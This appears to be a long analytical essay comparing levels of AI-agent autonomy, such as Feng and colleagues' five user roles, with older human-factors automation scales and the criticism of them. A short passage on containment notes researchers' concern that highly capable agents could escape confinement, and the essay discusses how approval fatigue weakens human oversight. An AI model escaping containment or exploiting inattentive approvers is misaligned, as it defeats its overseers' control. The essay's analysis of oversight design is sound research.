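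The best reply accepts the danger but disputes the paper's definition of full autonomy. The paper's table counts any model that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, whereas its introduction adds that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints". The difference is large because coding agents write and run new code all the time, since they can hardly test a repair otherwise. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, which is hard to reconcile with such agents having no clear benefit. The introduction's wording avoids this problem because it covers only agents that exceed their limits, which leaves the dispute about whether those limits hold.

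Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are robustly aligned with people's intentions and significantly limited. Feng and colleagues likewise allow for L5 agents in closed environments. Developers who cannot predict what code an agent will write can still cut its network connection and keep important files out of its reach. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that safety researchers worry about highly capable agents escaping such confinement, so containment works better for weak agents than for strong ones.

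A second reply is that human control can be weaker than it looks. Anthropic's researchers argue that requiring approval for every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits" (quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*). In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, an article from the makers of the coding tool Cursor, Gomes and McPeak add that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. Anthropic and Cursor's makers both sell coding agents, so they have a commercial interest in fewer interruptions.

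However, two of the four critics of full autonomy have since identified a similar problem. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires. They also criticise formal descriptions of the user's changing role for leaving out its mental demands. An approver, for example, must judge each decision as an expert would while tracking the agent's whole plan. They still want human oversight, but with better support, including clear limits on what an agent may do unasked, so that people can save attention for decisions that need judgment.

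The case against fully autonomous agents is therefore strongest for agents that nobody has contained or can stop. It is much weaker when applied to all agents that run their own code, but a policy based on the table alone would treat both groups the same.

### How much human involvement a task needs

The Human Agency Scale grades tasks. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, a Stanford study whose lead author also led the work on Co-Gym, defined five levels:

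- **H1:** the agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- **H2:** the agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
- **H3:** the agent and the human form an equal partnership that outperforms either alone.
- **H4:** the agent requires human input to complete the task.
- **H5:** the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Shao and colleagues' scale runs in the opposite direction from the others, with the least human involvement at its lowest level. They stress that a higher level is not inherently better, because different tasks suit different levels of human involvement.

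They then used the scale to survey American workers. They took tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and kept those that people do on a computer at least once a month, such as analysing credit data to decide how risky a loan would be. Between January and May 2025 they recruited workers through LinkedIn and two online platforms, Prolific and Upwork. Each worker first talked about their job in a short audio interview, then rated only tasks they knew. The final sample had 1,500 workers from 104 occupations, with at least ten from each, and covered 844 tasks. In parallel, 52 AI researchers and practitioners judged what level was feasible with the systems of the time, with at least two of them rating each task.

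H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers and experts chose the same level for 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5% of tasks, and less for about a quarter. The experts rated 16 occupations as mostly H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. They rated only mathematicians and aerospace engineers as mostly H5. Editors were the only occupation in which workers mostly chose H5.

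Shao and colleagues present the workers' answers as the level of involvement they desire, but the survey question was how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who would love to hand over a task might still choose H4 because the AI seems unreliable, and lack of trust was the most common worry in the interviews. Workers also rated how much they would want an AI to do the task if it could do all of it. The average rating was above the midpoint of the scale for 46.1% of tasks, even though workers had first been asked to think about job loss and enjoyment. Many workers would accept more automation than their H ratings suggest, provided that it worked.

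The definition of H3 also includes the claim that the partnership outperforms either partner alone. The workers saw only the phrase "Moderate Collaboration Needed" and could not test that claim. Their answers show that they expect to stay involved, but not that the results would be better or which role they would prefer. A worker who chose H3 might want to be a collaborator (L2), who divides the work with the agent, or a consultant (L3), who advises it.

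The experts' ratings are more outdated than the workers' because they describe the systems of early 2025. Placing mathematicians at H5, for example, would be hard to defend now. The experts didn't agree closely at the time either. Their agreement score for the H levels was 0.51, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

### The same words with different meanings

The word "consultant" causes the most confusion, because Morris and colleagues apply it to the AI and Feng and colleagues apply it to the user. At Level 2 of the Morris scale, a person does the work and consults the AI, for instance by asking it to summarise documents, whereas at L3 of the Feng scale the agent does the work and consults the user.

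Suppose a law firm allows its staff to use AI "up to consultant level". On Morris and colleagues' scale, a lawyer could ask a model to summarise contracts. On Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent could plan and carry out the entire review, occasionally asking the lawyer a question. The closest match to Feng and colleagues' consultant is Morris and colleagues' Level 4, where the AI is the expert and the human guides it.

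"Collaborator" is less likely to be misread because it describes both the user and the AI, though it is Level 3 for Morris and colleagues and L2 for Feng and colleagues. Morris and colleagues use "agent" for their highest level, whereas Feng and colleagues use it for software at any level. "Fully autonomous" has at least four meanings. It can describe an AI that acts well without continuous oversight (Morris and colleagues), a system that does everything without oversight (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel), a program that writes and runs its own code (Mitchell and colleagues), or an agent that its user can only watch or switch off (Feng and colleagues).

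A level number is also ambiguous unless the scale is named. "Level 1" means the AI is only a tool on Morris and colleagues' scale, while H1 on another scale means that no human takes part.

### One coding agent on every scale

Claude Code is an example of where the gradings differ. Suppose a user asks it to find out why an online shop's checkout page fails. The agent reads the files, writes and runs a short script that reproduces the fault, and changes the code. The user approves the edits and commands in manual mode, while a second AI model reviews them in auto mode.

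The comparison below also includes a four-level scale from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce. It grades systems by what a human must do for an action to go ahead. With no-action autonomy, the system only makes recommendations. With low-action autonomy, it acts if a human approves. With medium-action autonomy, it acts unless a human stops it, and with high-action autonomy, it acts without any human involvement. The comparison places the two modes on each scale by applying that scale's definitions.

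| Scale | What it grades | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | Level 4, expert | Level 4, close to 5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Work done without direction | A.2 by the supervision it needs, higher by its abilities | A.4 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control of the program | Fully autonomous | Fully autonomous |
| Shao and colleagues | Human involvement the task needs | Mostly H1 for programmers' tasks, according to experts | The same |
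| OECD | Human consent to actions | Low | Medium |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Low autonomy, but no exact match | Close to L4, approver |

The two scales differ most on manual mode. Mitchell and colleagues' table puts the agent at the top level, while Feng and colleagues' definition gives it low autonomy because the user can refuse almost every step. Both gradings are useful. Approving a script gives the user less control than approving a train ticket purchase, because the user may not understand what a long script will do. But the user can still refuse, which Mitchell and colleagues' table doesn't take into account.

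The OECD's scale is the simplest, but it describes manual mode best. Its low-action level fits an agent that chooses its own next step and then waits for approval, which falls between Feng and colleagues' roles. The scale is less informative about the rest of the work because it doesn't cover who made the plan or whether the user can edit the result.

Feng and colleagues' ratings differ from Mitchell and colleagues' table in the same way. Feng and colleagues place Replit Agent and GitHub Copilot Agent at L3 and SWE-agent and Devin at L4, but all four write and run code, so they would all count as fully autonomous in the table.

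Switching from manual to auto mode raises the agent's grade on the OECD's scale and on Feng and colleagues', but leaves it unchanged on Mitchell and colleagues' scale and the Human Agency Scale. A manager who wants to know how much of an employee's time the agent will take needs one of the first two scales. Mitchell and colleagues' scale is more useful to a security team deciding whether to run the agent on an isolated machine, because the agent can execute new code in either mode and a tired user may approve the wrong script.

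## Earlier automation scales that described what the human does

Most of the scales compared so far are only a few years old, but human-factors engineers have been developing theirs since the 1970s. They had to define the person's part precisely, because a pilot or plant operator who misunderstands it can cause an accident. Four of their scales, from undersea robotics, aviation, a laboratory study and self-driving cars, are closely relevant to the five roles of Feng and colleagues. All four include a role that Feng and colleagues leave out.

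### Ten levels for undersea work

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles by remote control. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and moving parts that a person controls from a distance, usually because the place is too remote or dangerous to visit. Computers could already take over some of this work, such as repeating a recorded arm movement, but nobody could build a robot that did all of it. Sheridan and Verplank listed ten ways to divide the work:

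1. The person makes all the decisions, then hands the job to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person is free to ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to perform it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person early enough to stop it.
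7. The computer does the whole job and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer does the whole job and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all and, if it does, whether to inform the person.

Suppose a mechanical arm has to take a nut off a bolt. At level 3 the computer recommends a grip, and the person may choose another. At level 5 the computer waits for the person to agree before using the grip, and at level 6 it announces the grip and goes ahead unless the person objects. From level 7 up, the person has no say in the decision, and the levels differ mainly in how much the computer tells the person.

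Kaber and Endsley (1997) explain in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* that Sheridan and Verplank made the list by assigning each of five functions to the person or the computer: getting options, selecting one, approving it, starting the action and telling the person about it. The five functions don't include giving advice or doing part of the work, so the list has no obvious place for a consultant or a collaborator.

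Later versions of the list changed its wording. At level 1 of the 1978 list, the computer carried out the person's decisions, but slides from the space-systems workshop GSAW (2020) describe level 1 as no automation, with the human performing the entire task. An agent that does only what its user tells it to do fits the original level 1 but not the later one.

The list became popular partly because it replaced a yes-or-no question with a choice among several designs. An article on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary describes a long debate among pilots and air traffic controllers about whether people should stay "in the loop" or become supervisors of automation. It argues that the debate should be about which level to use, and places the newer decision tools for controllers at levels 2 to 5 of its own version of the scale.

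### Pilots as managers of automation

Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, proposed guidelines for airliners on behalf of NASA. Highly automated two-pilot aircraft had by then been in service for about ten years, and American accident rates had stayed level or fallen. But Billings saw a new class of accidents arising from how crews and automation interacted. In Detroit in 1987, for example, a Northwest crew skipped a required check and took off with the wing flaps and slats wrongly set, and the automatic system that should have warned them failed. Billings thought such devices, which were usually reliable, may have changed how crews behaved, since pilots had come to treat a backup as their main source of warnings.

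The guidelines place the pilot's possible roles on a continuum from direct manual control to autonomous operation. Near the manual end, the pilot flies the aircraft. Displays may show where to steer, which is assisted manual control. In shared control, a computer may also modify the pilot's commands, for instance to keep the aircraft within safe limits. Further along, the pilot stops flying and manages the automation in one of three ways:

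- **Management by delegation:** the pilot sets targets, such as a heading, an altitude and a speed, and the autopilot follows them.
- **Management by consent:** the automation can work out what to do next but needs the pilot's explicit consent to do it.
- **Management by exception:** the automation acts on its own initiative, and the pilot can step in.

Under management by consent, the automation acts only if the pilot approves, while under management by exception it acts unless the pilot intervenes. A distracted pilot therefore delays the action in the first case and can let a mistaken one go ahead in the second.

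The survey *Automation management strategies* asked 206 airline pilots whether they preferred management by consent or management by exception. Most of them strongly favoured consent, and the reason they gave most often was control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was not critical. Consent requires attention, which pilots were less willing to give when they were busy or had little to lose. Some 78% said that automation had surprised them. The survey recorded what pilots prefer, which may not be what is safest.

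### Four functions and an experiment

Kaber and Endsley describe three roles for people who are "out of the loop", meaning that they no longer control a system directly. A supervisor oversees a computer that controls the process and can choose a new plan or take back control. A monitor waits for a critical event, such as a temperature drifting out of range. A passive information processor tries to understand what another controller is doing and then accepts or rejects it. The passive information processor is much like an approver (L4), and the monitor is like an observer (L5).

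Kaber and Endsley consider people ill-suited to all three roles. They list four typical problems: people miss changes, trust the computer too much, lose track of the situation and forget how to do the job by hand. They proposed keeping the person involved by dividing the work more carefully. The scale they used splits a job into four functions: monitoring the system's state by reading displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Each level assigns every function to the human, the computer or both.

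| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
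| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

This table is more informative than a single ranking because two designs can give the person the same amount of work but different kinds of it. For example, the person in a rigid system chooses, but only from the computer's options, while in automated decision making the person can add options but the computer chooses.

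To compare the levels, the researchers had thirty university students play a computer game. Boxes of various colours and sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. Students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and received penalties for those that reached the centre. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. The students played in four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to play by hand for a minute. In the other two, the game froze three times while the students answered questions about what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

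The students dealt with the most boxes under action support and batch processing, where they did all the planning and choosing themselves and the computer helped carry out their decisions. They dealt with fewer when student and computer both generated options, and it made no significant difference who selected the option. The ranking was different for missed boxes, with the fewest under the rigid system and automated decision making and the most under manual control.

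Batch processing was one of the best designs while the automation worked, but one of the worst when it failed. Students who had been lining up boxes in advance for the computer to process, as they did in batch processing and automated decision making, recovered more slowly from the failure and dealt with fewer boxes afterwards. Kaber and Endsley suggest that these students had been concentrating on future tasks and lost track of the present one.

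Judging by their answers to the questions, students understood the state of the game better when the computer made the selection or shared in it, probably because they had less to do. This was true even of automated decision making, although students recovered slowly when it failed. Apparently a person can understand a situation fairly well and still be slow to take it over.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), the fuller report of the work, concludes that performance was significantly worse when human and computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. The 1997 paper had credited such joint planning with reducing the number of overlooked boxes. The two conclusions rest partly on different measures, but the later one makes it difficult to recommend joint planning in general.

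Collaborators (L2) and consultants (L3) both take part in planning, so the result is a mild warning about those roles. It is mild partly because students in the box-elimination game had little time and no relevant knowledge that the computer lacked. A user who knows that a government dataset is unreliable, by contrast, can improve an agent's research plan. Thirty students are also a small sample for comparing ten designs.

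### Drivers, fallback-ready users and passengers

The familiar levels of self-driving cars come from SAE J3016, a standard published by SAE International, an association of engineers. The 2021 edition defines six levels of driving automation and the roles people play at each.

From Level 0 to Level 2, the person is the driver. A Level 0 car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency, but the driver does all the sustained driving. At Level 1, the car controls either its steering or its speed while the driver controls the other. At Level 2, the car controls both, but the driver must keep watching the road and correct the car immediately when necessary.

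At Level 3 the car does all the driving under specified conditions, such as slow traffic on a motorway. The person becomes a "fallback-ready user", who may stop watching the road but must take over when the car requests it. At Level 4 the car can bring itself to a safe stop if something fails, so nobody inside has to be ready to drive. Level 5 removes the restriction to specified conditions. At Levels 4 and 5 the person inside is a passenger.

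J3016 also defines roles for people outside the car. A remote driver drives it from elsewhere. A remote assistant gives information or advice to a driverless car that can't handle a situation, such as a blocked lane, but doesn't drive the car.

J3016 defines a feature's level by how the manufacturer intends it to work, which a test alone can't establish. Feng and colleagues similarly call autonomy a design decision. J3016 has also had more practical influence than the other three scales. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, cite it as proof that such levels can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice where safety is critical.

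### Matching the five roles to the older scales

The table below gives the closest match for each of the five roles. The last row describes a person who lets the machine proceed but can object, which none of those roles covers.

| Role | 1978 level | Billings's continuum | Four-function taxonomy | J3016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (L1) | 1 to 4, or 5 for an accepted suggestion | Assisted manual control | Action support or batch processing | Driver at Level 0 |
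| Collaborator (L2) | None | Delegation, in part | Shared control | Driver at Level 1, in part |
| Consultant (L3) | None | None | Automated decision making, in part | Remote assistant, in part |
| Approver (L4) | 5 for consequential actions, 7 or 8 for the rest | Consent | Blended decision making | Fallback-ready user, in part |
| Observer (L5) | Usually 8 | Autonomous operation | Full automation, nearly | Passenger |
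| No equivalent | 6 | Exception | Supervisory control | Driver at Level 2 |

Several cells contain ranges because the older scales grade one decision or function, while a role covers a whole piece of work. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) met the same difficulty in comparing its five levels for AI agents with the 1978 list. Its most autonomous agent, which can start new tasks and reorganise a team, corresponds to levels 8 to 10.

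**Operator.** An operator who asks for a summary has made the decision and leaves the agent to carry it out, which matches the original wording of level 1. Suggesting search queries is level 2. If the agent inserts a suggested line of code after the user accepts it, that single action is level 5. The operator still directs all the work, like a pilot who flies by hand with helpful displays. Action support and batch processing also fit this role because the human generates and selects the options in both. The nearest driving level is Level 0, where the driver does all the sustained work, although an operator, unlike a Level 0 driver, can hand over a subtask.

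**Collaborator.** The 1978 list has no level at which the person and the computer each do part of the job. Sheridan and Verplank discussed the idea elsewhere in their report, where they distinguished sharing control from trading it. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade it when one hands the task to the other. A collaborator (L2) both shares and trades control with the agent.

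Shared control in the four-function taxonomy closely matches the collaborator role, since human and computer both generate options and both implement them, while the human makes the final choice. Billings uses the same term for a computer that modifies the pilot's commands. His delegation level is closer to the collaborator role, since a collaborator also hands over defined pieces of work, but an autopilot doesn't help plan the flight or hand tasks to the pilot. A Level 1 driver who steers while the car controls the speed does half the driving but has to supervise the other half.

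The **consultant** (L3) is the role with the least precedent in the earlier scales. Neither the 1978 list nor the aviation continuum includes a person whose main task is to supply knowledge and preferences. The people in these scales decide, command, approve, object or watch. Automated decision making is closer, because the human contributes options and the computer chooses among them, but a consultant can also demand changes to the result. J3016's remote assistant, like a consultant, advises a machine that stays in charge. However, the car requests help only when it can't manage alone, so the assistant also resembles an approver.

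The approver role (L4) resembles management by consent in that a proposed action stays undone if the person doesn't respond. The two differ mainly in how much needs consent. Under the strict definition in the pilot survey, the automation may not act at all without consent, while an L4 agent asks only about consequential actions and takes the others on its own. Those other actions belong at level 7 if the agent always reports them, or level 8 if the user has to look them up.

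Strict consent is a better description of Claude Code's manual mode, in which most steps are at level 5.

Blended decision making fits the approver because the computer proposes an option and the human accepts it or chooses something else. If a user who refuses can only pick from the agent's list of alternatives, though, the exchange is a rigid system. The fallback-ready user is a weaker match for the approver because, although the machine also alerts this person when it can't continue, the person then has to do the driving.

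**Observer.** An activity log that the user may open corresponds to level 8. If the agent sent the log unasked, it would be at level 7, but the user would have no more power. Autonomous operation and full automation are close matches for this role because the person can't influence any single decision. They aren't exact matches, since in full automation the computer also does the monitoring, whereas an observer can read the log and press the off-switch. An observer has about as much influence as a passenger, who can end the journey but doesn't choose the lane.

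### The missing right to object

The role in the last row lets a person object to an action, but the agent doesn't need permission to take it. Suppose an agent that manages a shop's correspondence plans to send 2,000 customers a payment reminder at nine o'clock. An L4 agent asks the owner for approval, so the reminder is delayed if the owner is in a meeting all morning. An L5 agent sends it without asking, and an owner who dislikes the wording can only shut down the agent, which also stops its other work. An agent at level 6 of the 1978 list would notify the owner at eight and send the reminder at nine unless the owner blocked it. Blocking it wouldn't stop the agent's other work.

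Feng and colleagues' scheme has no role for the user in this design, who stays out of the work but can still stop one part of it. The L5 off-switch is a kind of veto, but it stops the entire run, and the scheme does not require the agent to give a warning before it acts. L3 seems closer, because a consultant can pause the agent and request changes. But an L3 agent must also seek its user's expertise and preferences, and the shop's agent asks for neither. An L2 user can take over at any time, but also shares the planning and the work.

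The older scales contain two versions of this right to veto. Level 6 notifies the person before the action, while a Level 2 driver gets no notice and has to interrupt the car as it moves. Management by exception and supervisory control can work either way. The difference hardly matters for a long, reversible job such as reorganising a document, since the user can stop it halfway and restore the old version. For an email or a bank transfer, only notice is useful. A stop button therefore protects the user only against mistakes in long, reversible jobs, even if the developer calls it a veto.

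The five roles leave out a person who can intervene while the agent acts, and people who have adapted the roles tend to restore that person. Safin and Balta's observer, for example, can intervene. Liu and colleagues kept the five roles, but their questionnaire for rating an agent's risk also scores human supervision separately. An agent gets the lowest score if a person must be in the loop for every action, the middle score if it acts while a human can intervene, and the highest if there is no real-time oversight.

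The gap can change such a rating. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, any agent at L5 is automatically high-risk, but an agent at L4 may be medium-risk if none of its other scores is high. An assessor rating the shop's agent would have to choose between L4 and L5, although neither describes the owner's role correctly. The safety controls the shop needs could depend on that choice.

Hasan and colleagues have a single level, for an agent that carries out assigned tasks, that covers both level 5 and level 6 of the 1978 list. They say that the human's part in the agent's decisions depends on the context. Their level includes the veto but doesn't show whether an agent will wait for an absent user or proceed.

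There is a reasonable case for leaving the role out, because a veto protects users only if they notice the warning in time, and human-factors researchers have long doubted that people monitor reliably. A designer might prefer to ask for approval only for serious actions. However, the pilots in the survey became more willing to accept management by exception when they were busy and the task was not critical, which is also when people are most likely to delegate work to an agent. A scale meant to describe agents therefore needs a name for this arrangement, even if it is sometimes a bad one. The simplest repair would be to add a separate role between approver and observer and to require that its description state how much notice the user gets.

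### How the five roles connect to this tradition

Feng and colleagues cite none of these four scales. The PDF version of their essay lists 44 references, and the web version adds two, neither of which is a work of human-factors engineering. One is Microsoft's documentation for AutoGen, a toolkit for building AI agents, and the other is a paper by South and colleagues on how a person can delegate authority to an agent in a way that others can verify.

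The essay draws on the older tradition indirectly, in two ways. Its definition of autonomy builds on robotics, through George Bekey's 2005 textbook *Autonomous Robots* and a 2024 taxonomy of robot autonomy by Kim, Anthis and Sebo. It credits the idea of organising levels around people to "Levels of AGI" by Morris and colleagues, who hope their levels will be useful in the way that the levels of autonomous driving have been. The five roles are therefore linked to J3016 through a scale that names its levels after the AI's role.

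The essay presents as open several questions that engineers had already studied in cockpits and control rooms, including how to keep an approver attentive. Feng and colleagues could also have checked their five roles against the 1978 list, whose level 6 falls between approving an action and learning about it afterwards. They don't cite the earlier work, but they may still have known it, or they may have arrived at the approver role independently, since asking permission is an obvious way to limit a machine.

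Liu and colleagues have since traced the history of graduated automation from Sheridan and Verplank through a later model by Parasuraman and colleagues to J3016 and "Levels of AGI". They adopt the five roles for their own framework but do not compare them one by one with the older levels. Hasan and colleagues compare only their own levels with the older ones in this way.

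## What the five roles add and which old objections still apply

Most of the five roles closely resemble existing roles in cockpits, control rooms and cars. Four other parts of the scheme could count as new: it treats autonomy as a design choice, lists the controls each level requires, has the agent ask its user for knowledge, and allows users to be AI systems. The list of controls is the clearest addition, while the other three mostly extend or revive older ideas. Some of the objections that human-factors researchers raised against earlier sets of levels also apply to this one.

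### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. The idea that a designer chooses the level dates back to at least 2000, when Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* as a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. They divided work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can therefore make a more detailed decision than picking one of five roles, such as automating the first two stages heavily and leaving the choice of action to a person.

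Earlier work also separated autonomy from capability. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) distinguished two meanings of "autonomy": self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage by itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. They could do a good deal alone, but a mistake would have been so serious that a large team of engineers directed them in detail. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the rovers were capable but had low autonomy.

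The argument is new mainly when compared with recent AI scales, such as those by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel and by Morris and colleagues, which tie autonomy more closely to capability. Human-factors engineers had never treated the link between the two as fixed.

### A list of required controls

The older levels already imply some controls. At level 5 of the 1978 list, the person needs a way to approve an action, and at level 6 they need a warning and a way to block it. Feng and colleagues list the controls separately and include some that fit none of the 1978 levels, such as a shared view of progress (L2) and ways to give detailed feedback (L3). A developer can use their list as a checklist, and a buyer can compare a product with it.

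The list requires an off-switch only at L5, so read literally, it would allow an L4 agent that its user cannot stop. Feng and colleagues probably don't intend this, since they describe the off-switch as the only control an observer has left, and their L3 example lets the user pause the agent. It is more sensible to read the list as requiring a way to stop every agent, but they would have to say so explicitly before anyone could certify agents against it.

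### Machines that ask for knowledge

The closest precedents for the consultant role (L3) are the human guide at Morris and colleagues' Level 4 and the remote assistant in the driving standard J3016. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, an undated design concept, describes automation that consults a human "as a colleague" when it can no longer work fully autonomously. It times and formats information so that the person can understand the question.

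The remote assistant and the workspace both help a machine in difficulty. An L3 agent also consults its user when nothing is wrong, because the user may have knowledge or preferences that the agent can't discover alone. Making this consultation the user's main job, and requiring an interface for it, is a modest addition.

### Users that are AI systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also allow one AI system to direct another. Earlier, in a 2002 chapter that Bradshaw and colleagues discuss, Brainov and Hexmoor measured an agent's autonomy by its independence from its surroundings or social group.

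Feng and colleagues also apply the five roles to AI users and predict how groups of agents will behave. If every agent in a group is L1, they all wait for somebody to assign them work. If every agent is L5, they may communicate so little that developers struggle to steer the group or find its errors. Feng and colleagues expect a mixture of levels, or many L2 agents, to work better, but they don't test this.

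The extension also makes a level easier to misread. If a software travel agent arranges a person's trip and approves every ticket purchase by a second agent, the second agent is at L4 even though the person never approves anything. One would need to know the level of every agent in the chain to tell how much say the person has.

An AI approver also can't take over a human approver's responsibility. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that only people can be responsible for the consequences of what a machine does. The travel agent can refuse a bad ticket, but if it accepts one, a person or a company has to answer for it.

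### One number for several variables

In 2012, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, told the department to stop debating how to define levels of autonomy. The retired officers, engineers and academics on the task force agreed unanimously that the definitions were irrelevant to real problems, according to Bradshaw and colleagues, who welcomed the conclusion and added their own objections.

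One old objection is that a single scale hides the balance between self-sufficiency and self-directedness. People trust a machine too much if they let it act freely in situations it can't handle, and underuse it if they restrict it in situations it can. Feng and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem because they grade only self-directedness, the agent's freedom from its user. Their levels don't show whether that freedom is justified, so a buyer also needs to know how well the agent performs.

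However, freedom from the user is itself a mixture of several things. Suppose a bookkeeper can use either of two agents to pay a company's suppliers. Both ask her to approve any payment above $5,000, and she can change that limit before each run. Otherwise they contact her only when they are stuck. Both have the controls that L4 requires and fit its description, but they divide the rest of the work differently:

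| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Who plans which invoices to pay | The agent | The finance director, in a fixed schedule |
| Who sends the payments | The agent | A clerk, using details the agent has prepared |
| Who can stop the run | The bookkeeper | Only the IT department |

At noon the bookkeeper learns that one supplier has been sending false invoices for $900 each. With Agent A, she stops the run. With Agent B, she has to find someone in IT while the small payments continue, although the clerk might notice the fraud first. The level doesn't show any of these differences. It also leaves out the finance director's part, because the director did not make the request and so isn't the agent's user.

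Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* quotes a US Federal Aviation Administration report on several airlines that met the same difficulty after writing rigid levels into their policies. With experience, the airlines concluded that the hierarchy did not exist. A pilot can switch on the autopilot and the automatic throttle separately, and using only the autopilot is not clearly a higher or lower level than using only the automatic throttle. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

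One reply is to calculate an overall level from its parts. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that a model based on the "degree of automation" can answer some of the doubts about using levels in design. The degree depends on which stages of the work the designer has automated and how far. This works for comparing two designs if one automates more at every stage. It helps less with the bookkeeper's agents, where the most important difference is who can stop them. The objection applies to the five roles whenever someone publishes the level alone, but it would mostly no longer apply if they also published answers to the three questions in the table.

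### A level for a product or for a moment

The Defense Science Board's task force also objected that a mission consists of many functions, some of them simultaneous, and that people and computers can share each one differently. In its view, Sheridan's levels were a tool for describing what was happening in a system. Developers had misread them as a property of a whole vehicle, and as steps of increasing difficulty that a development programme should work through.

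Endsley, who developed the ten-level taxonomy with Kaber, keeps the levels in *Situation awareness and the future of automation* but accepts much of this point. Under Endsley's approach, designers choose a level for each function, such as guidance or recognising objects, and decide when it applies. The five roles can work the same way. Some products already span several levels, so one permanent number for a product is often wrong, but a level for a stated mode or step can still be accurate.

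Feng and colleagues also say that more autonomy does not necessarily make an agent better. Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 can still lead readers to see L5 as the goal. The role names are less likely to give that impression, since few people would think of an observer as a more advanced approver.

According to Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Naikar (2018) also criticized levels for recording who does what but not who *can* do what. A team may depend on being able to reassign tasks when conditions change. This objection is weaker against the five roles than against most older scales, because the required controls include some that a user may never need, such as the ability to take over at L2.

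### How much levels help designers

Naikar was contributing to an exchange in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Kaber had opened the exchange with an article on the weaknesses of levels, but he still wanted to keep them. He called for more detailed levels that described how people respond to each one, so that a designer could look up the likely effects on performance, workload and awareness of the situation.

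Jamieson and Skraaning replied that decades of research had not produced reliable predictions, and that finer levels would not help if the concept was wrong. They examined a 2014 analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments and found consistent effects of the degree of automation. Only four of the experiments used participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning reviewed those four and added their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator.

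Jamieson and Skraaning compared the results of five studies using a rank correlation, which is 1 if performance always rises with automation, -1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship. For routine performance on the main task, the correlation was 1 for commercial pilots, -0.82 for military personnel in one study, and 0 in the other three studies. Five studies with different tasks can't show that levels never predict performance, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubted the ranking method. But a designer could not use these results to predict what more automation would do in a power plant.

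Some practitioners had given up on levels simply because they didn't find them useful. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oil-services company Schlumberger, described the 1978 list and Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy. He then asked whether anyone was finding levels useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson, who was in the audience, asked whether he had understood correctly, Chapman answered that drilling engineers considered the concept an abstraction that was not "fit for purpose".

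The other contributors disagreed about what should follow. Sheridan, a co-author of the original list, doubted that dividing work between people and machines could ever become a science. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes his view that design would remain mostly "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". Kaber reports that Cummings saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems. Endsley defended levels as useful but treated the level of automation as one variable in a larger model, which also covers the interface and how people monitor the system.

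Kaber's later advice is close to Endsley's position. He would have designers use levels at the start of a project to identify ways of dividing the work and estimate their effects, then turn to other methods, such as testing a prototype to see how people and machines depend on each other. This seems the most reasonable conclusion from the exchange, since levels can help a team describe its options even if they don't predict which one will work best.

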